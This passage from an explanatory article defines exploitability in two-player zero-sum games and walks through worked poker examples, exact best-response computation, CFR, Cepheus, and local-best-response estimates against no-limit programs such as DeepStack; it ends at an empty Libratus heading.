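# Exploitability: how much a best-responding opponent can win against a strategy

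## What exploitability measures

Exploitability measures a game strategy's worst-case performance. It is the average amount the strategy loses, compared with perfect play, to an opponent who knows it completely and plays the best possible reply. If exploitability is zero, no opponent can make the strategy earn less than perfect play would. The idea comes from game theory, and researchers who build poker programs rely on it heavily because match results are a poor guide to how sound a program is.

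Researchers commonly compare programs by having them play matches. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues describe two ways to evaluate a strategy, which are to enter it in a tournament or calculate its worst-case performance. Tournament results are noisy and can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. They also give only a relative ranking, and Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that the order can depend on which programs entered. Exploitability depends only on the strategy and the rules of the game.

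### The terms and the formula

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player wins whatever the other loses, so the two players' average winnings, u₁ and u₂, satisfy u₁ = −u₂.

A strategy, written σ, gives the probability of each action in every situation a player can face. Machine-learning papers call it a policy. Game states that the player cannot tell apart count as one situation, which game theorists call an information set. For example, a poker player holding two aces before any betting does not know the opponent's cards, so the strategy must give the same probabilities whatever those cards are.

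The best response to a strategy σ, written b(σ), is the strategy that wins the most against σ on average. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) also calls it the strategy's nemesis.

The value of the game, v, is what a player wins on average when both sides play perfectly. Playing perfectly means choosing the strategy with the best worst case. The minimax theorem guarantees that the most player 1 can be sure of winning equals the least that player 2 can hold player 1 to:

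v₁ = max over σ₁ of min over σ₂ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂) = min over σ₂ of max over σ₁ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂)

Player 2's value is the same number with the sign reversed, v₂ = −v₁.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In symbols, (σ₁*, σ₂*) is an equilibrium if u₁(σ₁*, σ₂*) ≥ u₁(σ₁, σ₂*) for every other strategy σ₁, and likewise for player 2. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's equilibrium strategy guarantees that player at least the value of the game, whatever the opponent plays.

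The exploitability of a strategy played from seat i is then the gap between the value of that seat and what the strategy earns against its nemesis:

εᵢ(σᵢ) = vᵢ − uᵢ(σᵢ, b(σᵢ))

Some papers, such as *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026), define exploitability from the opponent's side, as the best-responding opponent's winnings minus the game's value for that opponent. The number is the same because the game is zero-sum.

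The formula is awkward to use because it contains v, and finding v is about as hard as solving the game. One also cannot assume that v is zero, because some games favor one player. In heads-up limit Texas hold'em, the two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, the dealer has an advantage. In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) put this advantage between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb per hand, where an mbb is a thousandth of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. They could state that range only because they had first computed a nearly perfect strategy.

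Averaging over the two seats removes the problem. Poker players swap seats after every hand, so a complete program has a strategy for each, σ₁ and σ₂. Adding the two exploitabilities gives

ε₁(σ₁) + ε₂(σ₂) = (v₁ + v₂) − u₁(σ₁, b(σ₁)) − u₂(b(σ₂), σ₂)

The bracket is zero because one seat's advantage equals the other's disadvantage. The remaining terms are the best-responding opponent's winnings from each seat, and a program can compute both without knowing v. Their sum is called NashConv. Half of it is the average exploitability, which Johanson and colleagues use for poker programs.

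### Rock-paper-scissors

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The game treats both players alike, so its value is 0 and a strategy's exploitability is the average amount a best-responding opponent wins per round. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and ties the rest, for an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round. Always playing rock would average 0 and always playing scissors would average −0.25, so paper is the best response and the strategy's exploitability is 0.25.

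| Strategy | Against always-rock | Against always-paper | Against always-scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-heavy (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always-paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Uniform (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Head-to-head results do not rank strategies by exploitability. Always-paper is the most exploitable strategy possible in rock-paper-scissors, since scissors beats it every round, but it beats the rock-heavy strategy, which is a quarter as exploitable. The size of a loss can also be much smaller than a strategy's exploitability. Timbers and colleagues used A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning method, to train a program to play Leduc poker, a toy version with six cards. The program lost 0.72 a game to a near-equilibrium strategy, but its exact average exploitability was 2.39, slightly worse than that of choosing actions at random.

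Exploitability also doesn't measure how much a strategy wins against weak opponents. No opponent can beat the uniform strategy on average, but it wins nothing on average even against one who always plays rock. An unexploitable strategy guarantees a minimum average result, but it need not exploit opponents' mistakes. In two programming competitions held around 2000, bots played 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors, and the organisers added some deliberately weak bots. Lanctot and colleagues replayed 43 of these bots against each other. Uniform play averages 0 against that field, while Greenberg, the winner of the second competition, averaged +288 a match by predicting its opponents' next moves.

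Poker is less extreme, because an equilibrium strategy does profit when an opponent picks an action that is plainly inferior against it, but many errors are not of that kind. Caen and colleagues made flawed Leduc players by shifting an equilibrium strategy's probabilities only in situations where it mixes several actions. Those actions earn the same against an equilibrium opponent, so shifting between them loses nothing until the opponent adapts. Their wildest player, which raised far too often, had an exploitability of 1.26 big blinds per hand. The equilibrium strategy won only 0.018 from it, while a program trained to adapt won 0.839. Against the equilibrium strategy, however, the adapting program did about 0.05 worse than the equilibrium strategy itself would.

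*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, a 2026 paper on exploiting opponents safely, bounds what a player gives up by playing an equilibrium strategy. The loss is at most the opponent's exploitability, which is how much more than the value of the game a best response could have won.

### The player who always folds

The usual reference point for exploitability in poker is a player who folds at the first opportunity in every hand. In heads-up hold'em, one player posts the big blind and the other posts the small blind, which is half as much. The folding player loses 1 big blind per hand when posting the big blind, because the best response always raises, and 0.5 when posting the small blind. The average loss is 0.75 big blinds, or 750 mbb, per hand. Lisý and Bowling (2016) give this figure for scale in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*. (They write the unit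 mBB/h; mbb/g is also common.) A program with an average exploitability above 750 mbb per hand would lose less to a best-responding opponent by folding every hand.

Timbers and colleagues list a NashConv of 1.50 big blinds for the same player. This agrees with the earlier figure, which is an average over the seats, because NashConv is the sum.

The folding player is also a simple example of how v cancels. In limit hold'em, the dealer posts the small blind and the seat is worth about 89 mbb, so folding there falls short of perfect play by 500 + 89 = 589 mbb. The other seat is worth about −89 mbb, so folding there falls short by 1,000 − 89 = 911 mbb. The seat values cancel when the two shortfalls are added, giving a total of 1,500 mbb.

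### Sum, average or maximum

Recent papers differ on which of these quantities they call exploitability. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding*, define it as the sum of the two best-response values, which is NashConv, though they don't use that name. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, divide that sum by the number of players. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) uses an equivalent formula, half the difference between player 1's highest possible payoff against σ₂ and the worst-case payoff of σ₁. Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, defines it as the largest amount that any one player could gain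 by switching strategy.

The same play gets a different score under each rule:

| Rule | Rock-heavy against itself | Always-paper against rock-heavy | Always folding in both poker seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (NashConv) | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1,500 mbb |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.625 | 750 mbb |
| Maximum gain | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1,500 mbb |

In a two-player game the sum is always twice the average, so a reader who knows which one a paper uses can easily convert between them. The maximum has no fixed ratio to either. In the middle column, the always-paper player is already making the best reply, so it has nothing to gain. The rock-heavy player is losing 0.25 a round and could win 1 by switching to scissors, a gain of 1.25, so the maximum is 1.25. The term "the maximum" is also ambiguous, because Ganzfried describes another two-player version that takes the larger of the two strategies' exploitabilities,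 each measured against the value of the game. That version gives 1 for this pair.

The middle column also matters for results stated in terms of an ε-Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by switching. *Watermarked Game Solving via Perturbed Regret Minimization* (2026) uses the average, and notes that an average exploitability of ε guarantees only a 2ε-Nash equilibrium. Always-paper against rock-heavy reaches that limit, since the average is 0.625 and one player can gain 1.25.

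OpenSpiel, a library of games that many of these researchers use, adds to the confusion by reporting NashConv, which Caen and colleagues halve before printing. Where a paper is unclear, its figure for a known strategy can show which measure it uses. For example, always-fold should be 750 mbb under the average and 1,500 under the sum.

### Assumptions behind the number

Exploitability is defined for a fixed strategy, which a program that remembers earlier games or reuses earlier calculations may not have. *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example where the usual procedure produces the wrong answer. One player secretly picks heads or tails. A public coin toss then puts the second player in one of two situations, and the second player also picks heads or tails. The first player wins 1 if the picks match and loses 1 if they differ.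 The second player is unexploitable as long as their probability of picking heads averages one half across the two situations.

Their program, PlayCache, plays as the second player. It plays heads in whichever situation it meets first and tails in the other, and permanently stores both choices. A researcher who records its choice in each situation gets heads in one and tails in the other, a strategy with zero exploitability. But PlayCache always plays heads in its first match, so an opponent who knows this can play heads and be certain to win. The harm is limited to that match, and over a long series the average result returns to the value of the game. Šustr and colleagues propose judging such programs by their worst average result over a series of matches, a measure that reduces to ordinary exploitability when the strategy never changes.

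The opponent in the definition knows every probability in the strategy, but it does not see hidden cards or know what the strategy's next random choice will be. An opponent who could foresee those choices would win every round of rock-paper-scissors against anybody, so the uniform strategy would look as bad as always playing paper. Timbers and colleagues apply the same limit when they train a poker program to act as the best-responding opponent. The program guesses the other player's cards from the betting so far and never searches from the actual deal.

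Exploitability is also an average, so even a best-responding opponent can lose over many hands. Bowling and colleagues cite a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds for a single hand of limit hold'em. With that standard deviation, an opponent with an edge of 100 mbb per hand, which is large between serious programs, would still be behind after 10,000 hands about one time in forty.

The definition applies only to games with exactly two players whose interests are opposed. Ganzfried extends his formula to three or more players, where a score of zero still identifies an equilibrium, but an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a fixed minimum payoff regardless of what the others do. The definition does cover games that can only be won or lost, but exploitability is a poor way to tell strong programs apart in them. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program with one losing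 line scores the same as a program that always resigns.

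## Computing exploitability exactly

To find a strategy's exploitability, a program has to find the best response and work out how much it wins. One pass over the game tree, the diagram of every possible sequence of deals and actions, does both. The strategy under test stays fixed throughout, so the responder is the only one making decisions and never needs to randomise. Johanson and colleagues describe the standard procedure:

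1. Start at the beginning of the game and follow every sequence of deals and actions that the responder could observe.
2. Carry forward a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state. In poker, the hidden states are the hands the fixed player may hold. Each entry, known as a reach probability, is the chance that the deal produces that hand and the fixed player then takes the actions seen so far.
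3. At the end of the game, multiply the responder's payoff against each hidden state by that state's reach probability, and add up the results.
4. Pass these totals back towards the start. Where chance or the fixed player acts, add the branches together, because the reach probabilities already allow for how likely each branch is. Where the responder acts, keep the branch with the highest total.
5. The total that arrives at the start is the best response's average winnings.

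The responder makes one choice per information set, so step 4 has to compare totals summed over all the hidden states in that set.

### A worked example: Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker is a tiny game with three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Each player antes 1 and receives one card. Player one can check or bet 1. If player one checks, player two can check or bet 1. A player facing a bet either calls or folds, and if nobody folds, the higher card wins. A player therefore wins or loses 2 if there is a bet and a call, and 1 otherwise.

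Suppose player two calls a bet, or bets after a check, only with the king. The six possible deals each have probability 1/6. If player one holds the jack, player two has the queen or the king, each with a reach probability of 1/6.

- **Betting.** Player two folds the queen, which adds 1/6 × 1, and calls with the king, which adds 1/6 × (−2). The total is −1/6.
- **Checking.** The queen checks and wins the showdown, which adds −1/6. The king bets. Player two never bets the queen, so the queen's reach probability after a bet is 0, and player one does best to fold, which adds another −1/6. The total is −1/3.

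Player one should therefore bluff with the jack. With the queen, checking and folding to a bet totals 0, which is better than the −1/6 from betting. With the king, player one wins 1 whatever they do, for a total of 1/3. Adding the three totals gives −1/6 + 0 + 1/3 = 1/6 per hand. This is the average of −1/2 with the jack, 0 with the queen and +1 with the king, since player one receives each card a third of the time.

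Kuhn poker is worth −1/18 per hand to player one under perfect play. Player two's cautious strategy loses 1/6 per hand to a best response, so its exploitability is 1/6 − (−1/18) = 2/9.

In equilibrium, player two also calls with the queen a third of the time and, after a check, bluffs with the jack a third of the time. The same procedure then gives player one exactly −1/18.

| Player one's card | Against the cautious player | Against the equilibrium player | Against the cautious player, seeing the hidden card |
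|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1/2 | −1 | 0 |
| Queen | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| King | +1 | +7/6 | +1 |
| Average | 1/6 | −1/18 | 1/3 |

The last column shows the result of a common programming error, letting the responder choose separately for each hidden card. With the jack, such a responder bluffs against the queen and gives up against the king, so it averages 0 instead of −1/2. It wins 1/3 overall, which would make the exploitability 7/18. The program also gives 1/3 against the equilibrium player, so its output doesn't distinguish a bad strategy from a perfect one. Testing the code on a known equilibrium is a good way to catch the mistake.

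### Making it work for limit hold'em

The procedure visits each game state only once, but two-player limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ of them. At three billion states a second, one pass would take about ten years. In 2011 Johanson and colleagues cut the work to about a day with four changes, none of which involves approximation.

The most important change was to walk a smaller tree that contains only public events, meaning the bets and the shared cards. The responder can hold up to 1,326 different two-card hands, but the fixed player cannot see which one, so the same list of reach probabilities applies to all of them. The program looks up the fixed strategy once instead of 1,326 times, then passes back a list of values with one entry per responder hand. It still picks the best action for each hand separately. The researchers estimated that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.

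The program also speeds up the evaluation at the end of hands. Only the ranking of hands matters at a showdown, so the program sorts them by strength and keeps running totals of the probability that the opponent holds something weaker, equal or stronger. Two players can't hold the same card, so it subtracts the opposing hands that contain either of the responder's cards. That subtracts the hand containing both cards twice, so the program adds it back once. The evaluation ran 7.7 times faster than comparing every responder hand with every opposing hand, and gave the same values.

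Suits have no rank in poker, so many deals are equivalent, differing only in which suit is which. Keeping one deal from each group of equivalent deals, and weighting it by the size of the group, made the public tree 21.5 times smaller. This is valid only if the strategy being tested plays equivalent deals identically.

Finally, the researchers split the tree at the flop, when the first three shared cards appear. Seven betting sequences lead to a flop and there are 1,755 distinct flops, which makes 12,285 independent subgames per seat and 24,570 in total. Each subgame took about four and a half minutes, so all of them took 76 CPU-days, which 72 processors could finish in just over a day. As a check, the researchers computed the exploitability of a player who always raises. The result, 3,698 mbb per hand, matched a figure that a poker forum member had worked out independently in 2007.

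### How exploitable the best programs were

The new method gave the first exact figures for serious hold'em programs. Several competitors in the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition agreed to have their entries measured. The middle column below gives each program's result against Rockhopper, the competition's top-ranked entry.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper (mbb per hand) | Exploitability (mbb per hand) |
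|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | n/a | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

Four programs finished within 10 mbb per hand of Rockhopper, yet their exploitability ranged from 135 to 399. Rockhopper was more than twice as exploitable as either version of Hyperborean. These are large numbers, given that always folding loses 750 and a strong professional aims to win about 50. However, Johanson and colleagues doubted that an opponent could win the full 135 from Hyperborean without knowing its whole strategy in advance.

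### Safety against winnings

PULPO won the competition's bankroll event, which ranked programs by how much they won from the whole field, despite being the second most exploitable program in the table. It was the only program there that did not attempt equilibrium play. It always takes the same action in the same situation, and its strategy wins more from weak opponents but can lose more in the worst case. A player has to depart from equilibrium to win more than an equilibrium strategy would, and doing so usually lets a well-informed opponent exploit the player.

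The 2007 paper *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* introduced restricted Nash response, a way to control this tradeoff. The designer starts with a model of how the opponent plays, then solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play freely. Setting p to 0 gives an equilibrium strategy. Setting it to 1 gives a best response to the model, which can lose heavily if the model is wrong. Values in between can be a good compromise. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) studied a Leduc opponent who calls far too often, using a perfect model of that opponent. With p at 0.5, the strategy captured 46% of the best response's extra winnings and had 6% of its exploitability.

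In practice, the model of the opponent comes from observed play and may be wrong, so Li and Huang check the finished strategy. Their program acts on a tendency only when the evidence clearly distinguishes it from equilibrium play. It then computes a restricted response, measures that response's exploitability with an exact best response, and uses it only if the exploitability is within a set limit. An error in the model can reduce the program's winnings, but it can't make the program use a strategy that exceeds the limit.

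They tested this on 24 flawed Leduc opponents over 800 hands each, with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. In the final fifth of the hands, the program won 0.209 more chips per hand than equilibrium play. A simpler program, which played a best response to the same kind of model half the time and an equilibrium strategy otherwise, gained a similar 0.227, but its exploitability reached 2.04. In a game this small, the exact check takes about 3 milliseconds, compared with 6.6 seconds to compute the strategy. Safety still reduced the gains considerably, since perfect knowledge of every opponent would have gained 1.169. Opponents whose errors were small and spread over many situations were particularly hard to exploit, because confirming such an error can take around a thousand observations.

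A strategy trained to win more is not always more exploitable. The University of Alberta's Polaris, which narrowly beat human professionals in 2008, included an aggressive strategy trained with a 7% bonus for winning. In the real game, that strategy was exploitable for 227 mbb per hand, slightly less than the 235 for the version trained without a bonus. Johanson and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have hidden some of the errors caused by simplifying the game.

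### Counterfactual regret minimization

Hyperborean and Polaris were both built with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the algorithm that Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. Two strategies play each other over many rounds. For each action in each information set, the program records a regret, which is how much more the player would have earned by always choosing that action there. It weights the regret by the probability that chance and the opponent would bring the game to that point if the player tried to reach it. In the next round, the player chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If three actions have regrets of 3, 1 and −2, their probabilities become 3/4, 1/4 and 0.

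This process lowers exploitability because of a simple identity. A player's overall regret, R, is the average amount by which the best single strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have beaten what the player actually earned. In a zero-sum game the two players' actual earnings cancel when the regrets are added, leaving

R₁ + R₂ = u₁(b(σ̄₂), σ̄₂) + u₂(σ̄₁, b(σ̄₁))

where σ̄₁ and σ̄₂ are the players' average strategies over all the rounds. The right-hand side is their NashConv. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that each player's regret after T rounds is at most Δ|I|√|A| / √T, where Δ is the range of possible payoffs, |I| is the number of the player's information sets and |A| is the largest number of actions available at any of them. The bound shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes four times as many rounds.

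The guarantee covers only the game that the program solves. Limit hold'em has about 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets, too many for the computers of the time, so Zinkevich and colleagues solved an abstraction, a smaller version of the game. They sorted hands into ten groups of similar strength in each betting round, which left about 57 million information sets. After two billion iterations, the strategy's exploitability within the abstraction was 2.2 mbb per hand. They warned that an opponent from outside the abstraction might still exploit it. A real opponent can play hands in the same group differently, which the best response inside the abstraction cannot do.

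### When more training makes a strategy worse

In *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*, Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012) ran CFR on a ten-group abstraction and calculated the exact exploitability of the resulting strategies in full hold'em. It fell to 277 mbb per hand within about 45 minutes, then climbed slowly to 305, even though exploitability within the abstraction kept falling. With a different abstraction of almost the same size, it fell to 241 and then rose to 289. The researchers call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data.

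Larger abstractions generally produced less exploitable strategies. Researchers had found toy games in which a finer abstraction produced a more exploitable strategy, but Johanson and colleagues saw no such reversals in limit hold'em when they increased the abstraction's size and kept the same grouping method.

The 2012 paper's remedy, CFR-BR, restricts only one of the players to the abstraction. The opponent plays the full game and, except in the early betting rounds, uses a best response to the current strategy. The abstracted player therefore trains directly against the weaknesses that exploitability measures. With the same two abstractions, exploitability fell from 305 to 93 and from 289 to 61. Even a strategy small enough to fit on a floppy disk reached 218, better than five of the seven 2010 programs in the table.

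The safer CFR-BR strategies lost between 17 and 26 mbb per hand in matches against the ordinary CFR strategies from the same abstractions. This is expected because an ordinary CFR strategy is close to unbeatable by any other strategy in its abstraction, while CFR-BR gives up some of that strength to guard against opponents outside the abstraction.

### Cepheus

In 2015 Bowling and colleagues announced Cepheus, a program that plays two-player limit hold'em almost perfectly. They solved the full game without abstraction, merging only situations that were equivalent by symmetry. Their algorithm, CFR+, never lets a regret fall below zero, so an action that did badly early on is used again as soon as it does well. Compression reduced the storage needed from 262 terabytes to less than 11. The calculation ran for 68.5 days on 200 computers and used 900 core-years. Using the best-response method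 from 2011, they measured the final strategy's exploitability at 0.986 mbb per hand.

Bowling and colleagues describe the game as "essentially" solved because the strategy is not perfect, but a human lifetime of play would be too short to show it. They imagine someone who plays the best response without a mistake, at 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That comes to about 61 million hands. Given the standard deviation of 5 big blinds per hand, the smallest edge that such a player could establish with 95% confidence is

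1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.001 big blinds, or about 1 mbb per hand.

Cepheus falls just under this threshold, so even a perfect opponent would have at least a one-in-twenty chance of being behind after a lifetime of play.

Researchers also tested older programs against Cepheus, a nearly perfect opponent, and the losses were small. Hyperborean 2009 had an exploitability of 441 mbb per hand but lost only 19 to Cepheus. The 2008 version had a much lower exploitability, 267, but lost slightly more, 22.5. A CFR-BR program from 2012 had about a third of the exploitability of Hyperborean 2011 (37 against 106), but their losses to Cepheus were too close to tell which program did better.

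Cepheus still wins against people. Visitors to its website played more than 3.5 million hands against it. Among those who played at least 500 hands, even the strongest fifth lost an average of 87 mbb per hand.

### Exact figures in recent research

Researchers now mostly use exact exploitability to test new methods on games small enough to search completely. Li and colleagues used language models to write and improve game-playing programs, selecting them by their match results. They then measured the programs' exploitability, which had never been a training goal, in Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and liar's dice. The new search rules did well. In Leduc, they were less exploitable with 100 simulated games per move than a standard search method was with 1,000. But another evolved component, which guessed the opponent's hidden cards from their actions, raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc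 and from 0.47 to 0.57 in liar's dice, probably because a best-responding opponent can act deceptively and make those guesses wrong.

In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (2026) trained programs that learn a model of a game and practise inside it. They computed exact NashConv for Leduc, for a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves, and for Goofspiel, a bidding game, with five cards. In Leduc, their default settings did worse than the same learning algorithm without a model, and they traced the problem to errors in how the model represented the deal. Goofspiel with 13 cards was too large for an exact calculation, so they trained opponents against each finished program and reported the most those opponents won, which is only a lower bound on NashConv. They warn against comparing these figures with the exact ones, or with bounds from a different amount of training.

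## Estimating exploitability in no-limit poker

In no-limit hold'em, a player can bet any number of chips up to everything they have left. The two-player version in the Annual Computer Poker Competition gives each player 200 big blinds at the start of every hand. This version has over 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, according to Lisý and Bowling. Limit hold'em has about 10¹⁴, and calculating exploitability exactly in that game takes 76 CPU-days. No computer could search the whole no-limit tree, so researchers look for a lower bound on exploitability instead, which is an amount that some opponent demonstrably wins from the strategy.

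### Why any opponent gives a lower bound

By definition, a best response wins at least as much as any other opponent. If σ is the strategy under test and τ is any strategy that the rules allow, then

u(b(σ), σ) ≥ u(τ, σ)

where u is the opponent's average winnings over both seats. Averaging over the seats cancels the value of the game, so the right-hand side is a lower bound on average exploitability. The opponent τ doesn't have to play well, but it does have to play legally, without looking at hidden cards.

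Every match result therefore gives a rough lower bound on a strategy's exploitability, though usually a weak one. In the 2016 competition, the runner-up, Slumbot, lost about 12 mbb per hand to the winner, Baby Tartanian8. Allowing for luck in the cards, Slumbot's exploitability is at least about 12 mbb per hand, and it could be far higher. If the opponent loses the match, the bound is negative and adds no information, because exploitability is never negative.

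### Local best response

To get a stronger bound, Lisý and Bowling designed an opponent that knows the tested strategy completely but looks only one action ahead. They call it local best response (LBR). It keeps track of the other player's range, which is the probability of each hidden hand that player may hold given their actions so far. LBR works as follows:

1. At the start of a hand, give equal probability to every two-card hand that doesn't contain one of LBR's own cards.
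2. After each action by the tested program, multiply each hand's probability by the chance that the program takes that action with that hand. Then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule.
3. Work out w, the chance of winning against this range if both players check or call until the end. LBR goes through every possible set of remaining shared cards to do this.
4. Value a call at w × P − (1 − w) × c, where P is the pot and c is the amount to call. If there is nothing to call, this is the value of checking. Folding is worth 0.
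5. For each bet size a, find f, the share of the range that would fold, and w′, the chance of winning against the hands that would stay in. The bet is worth f × P + (1 − f) × [w′ × (P + a) − (1 − w′) × (c + a)].
6. Take the action with the highest value, or fold if nothing is worth more than 0.

As an example of step 2, suppose the range is half strong hands and half weak ones, and the program bets with 90% of its strong hands and 30% of its weak ones. After a bet, the two groups have weights of 0.45 and 0.15, so the range is 75% strong.

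Now suppose that it is the last betting round, the pot is 10, there is nothing to call, and LBR has a 40% chance of winning. Checking is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4. A bet of 10 would make 60% of the range fold, and LBR would have a 25% chance against the rest. The bet is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 10) = 6 − 1 = 5

so LBR bets. It loses money on average when the program calls, but the bet also drives out hands that would have beaten it half the time.

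LBR assumes that the program will only call or fold, so the value of 5 is wrong if the program sometimes raises. The bound is still valid because LBR uses these values only to choose an action. It then plays the hand out, and the researchers count the chips it actually wins. Poor choices can lower the bound but, apart from sampling error, can't make it too high.

The method needs the program's probabilities for every hand it might hold, not just the one it was dealt. If the program has to look these up one hand at a time, testing n bet sizes takes up to 1,326n + 1 times as long as an ordinary match. Many programs that solve part of the game during play produce the probabilities for all hands at once, which reduces the factor to about n + 1. Lisý and Bowling needed up to eight hours for each batch of 1,000 hands with their largest set of bets.

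### What LBR won from competition programs

The top three programs of 2016 finished within 24 mbb per hand of one another in their matches. Lisý and Bowling tested two of these programs, Slumbot and Act1, along with two older ones from the University of Alberta. They didn't test the winner because its developers couldn't take part before the paper's deadline.

They also tested a program called Full Cards, which treats every hand separately instead of grouping similar ones. To keep the calculation manageable, it plans for only four actions (fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything) and starts with 100 big blinds. The table shows LBR's winnings in mbb per hand. Where LBR acted only in the last two betting rounds, it checked or called in the earlier ones.

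| Program | Fold or call only, all rounds | Pot-sized bet or all-in, last two rounds | 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 56 bet sizes, last two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 2,429 | 3,302 |
| Full Cards | −424 | −536 | 1,607 | 2,403 |

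After allowing for sampling error, each of the four competition programs lost more than 3,180 mbb per hand in its worst setting, over four times the 750 a player loses by always folding. Slumbot lost about 4,000 mbb per hand to LBR, compared with 12 to the competition's winner.

Most of the programs' losses to LBR come from card abstraction, the grouping of similar hands. LBR still won over 4,700 from each of the two Hyperborean programs when it used only bet sizes included in their simplified games, so the programs never had to round an unfamiliar bet. Lisý and Bowling also say that recent competition programs are close to equilibrium within their simplified games. The remaining explanation is that the programs play different hands in the same group alike.

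Full Cards has the opposite weakness. LBR couldn't beat it using only the bet sizes Full Cards was designed for, but won 2,403 when it could use others. Full Cards treats a bet of any other size as if it were a nearby size it was designed for. Choosing at random between nearby sizes only reduced LBR's winnings to 1,981.

### How the method fails

A player who always calls is a useful test case because the best response is easy to work out. The responder waits until all the shared cards are out, then bets everything whenever its chance of winning is above one half. This happens in half of all hands, and the responder wins three-quarters of those bets. With 200 big blinds at stake, it wins an average of 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand.

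LBR won only 34 when it acted in every round. It bet everything as soon as it was ahead, and later cards turned some of those into losing hands. When the researchers made it wait until the last two rounds, it won 49.

Waiting increases LBR's winnings even more against real programs. With 56 bet sizes, LBR won 574 from Hyperborean 2014 when it acted in every round and 4,675 when it waited. Lisý and Bowling attribute this to large early bets, which use up LBR's chips before it has learned much about the other hand, or make the program fold before the pot has grown. Extra bet sizes can also reduce LBR's winnings. Slumbot lost more when LBR had two bet sizes than when it had 56. Since LBR is a legal opponent under every setting, a researcher can try several and report the largest result.

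LBR can miss a weakness altogether and lose to an exploitable strategy. It lost 536 mbb per hand to Full Cards when both sides used the same few bet sizes. That restricted game is small enough to calculate a full best response exactly, and that best response won 90 mbb per hand against Full Cards.

For the same reason, LBR can't reliably rank programs. Act1 lost less to LBR than Slumbot did, but Act1 may have weaknesses that are harder to find by looking one action ahead.

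### DeepStack

Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) introduced DeepStack, a program that doesn't store a complete strategy. Whenever it has to act, it solves the part of the game just ahead and uses a neural network to estimate what each hand is worth beyond that point. Because it starts from the actual cards and pot, it doesn't have to round the opponent's bets.

They proved an upper bound for this approach, which limits exploitability from the other direction:

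exploitability < k₁ε + k₂/√T

Here ε is the largest error in the network's estimates, T is the number of rounds of counterfactual regret minimization at each decision, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem's guarantee doesn't hold for the program that played, because DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes in order to act at human speed.

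LBR lost to DeepStack in all four settings Moravčík and colleagues tried, by between 383 and 775 mbb per hand. In one setting, LBR could choose from 56 bet sizes just after the first three shared cards, where DeepStack depends most on its network. These results are good evidence that DeepStack lacks the weaknesses that made older programs lose thousands of mbb per hand. They don't show that its exploitability is low, since LBR also lost to Full Cards in a setting where a better opponent would have won. Moravčík and colleagues write that the tests don't prove DeepStack flawless. Their summary table lists a 0 for DeepStack, which, according to a footnote, means that LBR found no positive lower bound, not that exploitability was measured as zero.

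DeepStack also played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won 492 mbb per hand. The researchers adjusted for luck with AIVAT, a statistical method that uses the program's own estimates of each hand's value, and got 486 ± 40. Eleven players finished the full 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. These match winnings came against people who didn't know DeepStack's probabilities and had at most a few thousand hands to look for mistakes.

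### Libratus

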